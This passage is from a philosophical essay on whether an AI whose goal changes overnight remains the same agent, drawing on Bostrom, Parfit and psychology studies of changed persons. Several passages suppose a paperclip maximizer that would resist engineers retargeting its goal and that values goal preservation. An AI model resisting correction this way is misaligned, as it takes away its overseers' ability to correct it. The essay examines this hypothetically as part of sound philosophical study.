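| Plan | Does the hardware survive? | Does the goal survive? | Future paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap the machine and run a copy of its program elsewhere | No | Yes | 1,000 |
| Keep the machine and make it want staples | Yes | No | 0 |
| Scrap the machine, delete the program and give the wire to a stationery company | No | No | 2,000 |

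Between the first two plans, the machine would rather lose its hardware than its goal, as Bostrom would expect. But it ranks the last plan highest, in which neither survives, because that plan leads to the most paperclips.

Bostrom also suggests that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds. A population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he says, it might be better to distinguish the processes in it by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities. Keeping the same goal would then be a key part of survival.

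That favours the two-agent description, but only for some purposes. Counting goals is useful for predicting how such a population will use the world's iron, and by that method one agent ended on Monday night. But to find out where Tuesday's machine learned to find the iron, it is more useful to follow its memories, which go back to Monday and earlier. Bostrom's suggestion is about which way of counting is useful, so it doesn't show that only one of them is correct.

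### Parfit on what matters

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into the body of a different brother. Both resulting people seem to remember his life and have his character. He can't be both, since they are two people, and there is no reason he should be one rather than the other. He concluded that the best description is that he is neither. But if only one half had survived, he would have been the person who received it, and it is hard to see how the success of the second transplant could make the outcome a failure. His relation to each of them therefore contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity.

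According to Parfit, psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Two people are connected, to varying degrees, by direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting desires. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. In the gradual version of our story, each day's machine is strongly connected to the next day's, so the last is continuous with the first, though they have no goal in common. In the overnight version, memories and skills connect Monday's machine to Tuesday's, but the goal doesn't.

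Once we know all this, there may be nothing more to find out. Parfit compared such cases to a club that stops meeting, after which some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. We can ask whether it is the same club or a new one exactly like it. But if the old club had no rule about being restarted, either answer only describes facts we already know. Similarly, "one agent whose goal changed" and "two agents, one after the other" could be two descriptions of the same facts.

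Parfit was writing about what people have reason to care about. An ordinary paperclip maximizer doesn't care about identity or psychological continuity for its own sake. It has the same reason to resist the engineers whether or not the changed machine would still be the same agent, because there will be fewer paperclips. Identity does matter to a machine whose goal is "that I make paperclips". If the engineers divide its program between two new machines, it needs to know whether their paperclips count as its own, and its designers may never have decided that.

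### What people say about changed persons

Psychologists have studied which changes make people say that somebody is no longer the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions of the story, in which Jim either came out of surgery unchanged or lost one thing, such as his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. They then rated whether the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

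People rated Jim as most changed when he lost his conscience, with an average of 4.8. The version closest to our machine, in which he no longer wants anything, averaged 3.7, slightly on the side of his still being Jim. In a second study, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 60.7 and non-moral desires and preferences 40.4. Wanting to be a doctor scored only 35.5. Moral traits also ranked first in three further studies, about a soul that moves to a new body, reincarnation, and a friend met again after 40 years.

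By analogy, people might regard a switch from paperclips to staples as a fairly minor change, and a switch from protecting people to making paperclips as a much deeper one. But the participants were judging humans, who have many desires, and Jim lost his desires without gaining new ones.

The results seem stable. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication, Feldman and Wong's *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (2025), and counts it as successful. The main dispute is about what participants mean. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many experiments of this kind fail to separate identity from similarity. For example, someone who says a friend came back from a year abroad "a different person" means that she has changed, not that she is literally someone else. De Freitas and three co-authors (2018) replied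 that people take moral goodness to be the quality that defines a person, so that the person no longer exists once it is gone.

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this by repeating three versions of Jim's story with 183 people. They asked whether he was still Jim, and also how many people the story described, not counting the doctors. They excluded the 12 participants who answered three or more to the second question.

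| Jim after surgery | "Still Jim", Strohminger and Nichols (7 = complete disagreement) | "Still Jim", Schwenkler and colleagues (7 = strong disagreement) | Counted one person, Schwenkler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.93 | 86.0% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| No moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.22 | 93.2% |

The changes again made participants less willing to call him Jim, though this time the difference between losing memories and losing a conscience wasn't statistically significant. But the changes had no detectable effect on the number of people participants counted. Most of those who doubted that he was "still Jim" must therefore have meant that he was very different, not that someone else had replaced him.

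Strohminger and Nichols have since come to a similar conclusion in a study with Vilius Dranseika. The study was in Lithuanian, which has separate expressions for being the same individual and being the same in character. According to the abstract in INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, people who call a morally altered person dramatically different mean that he is "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact".

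Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, defend the earlier reading by asking what people would do. They had 290 participants imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. When both patients had also lost their consciences, 40 per cent said that neither was their loved one, compared with 18 per cent when the swap caused no psychological change. Participants then had to decide which patient to save. Everett and colleagues reason that if we think somebody is still our mother, we should think we have the same duties to her, and they take their results to show that people are responding to something like identity. But we may also feel that we owe less to someone who has become heartless, even if we are sure who she is. In the story, the patients who lost their consciences had also stopped caring about the people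 they used to love.

Even if all participants agreed, we would learn only how people apply the words "same person". They could all be wrong, as people once were when they thought whales were fish. They could also use "same" in more than one sense. Joshua Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* points out that a man whose character has changed is still himself in an obvious sense, since his bank would still let him withdraw his money. People could use "same" in that sense at the bank and in another at a reunion without being wrong either time.

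Register gives such studies a larger role in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?* He holds that how we think about the self partly determines what the self is, so evidence about the concept is also evidence about the self. If this is right for humans, experiments could help show what it takes for Jim to survive. It is less clear whose concept would matter for our machine. The machine may have no concept of itself beyond a record of which arms it can move, and that record did not change between Monday and Tuesday.
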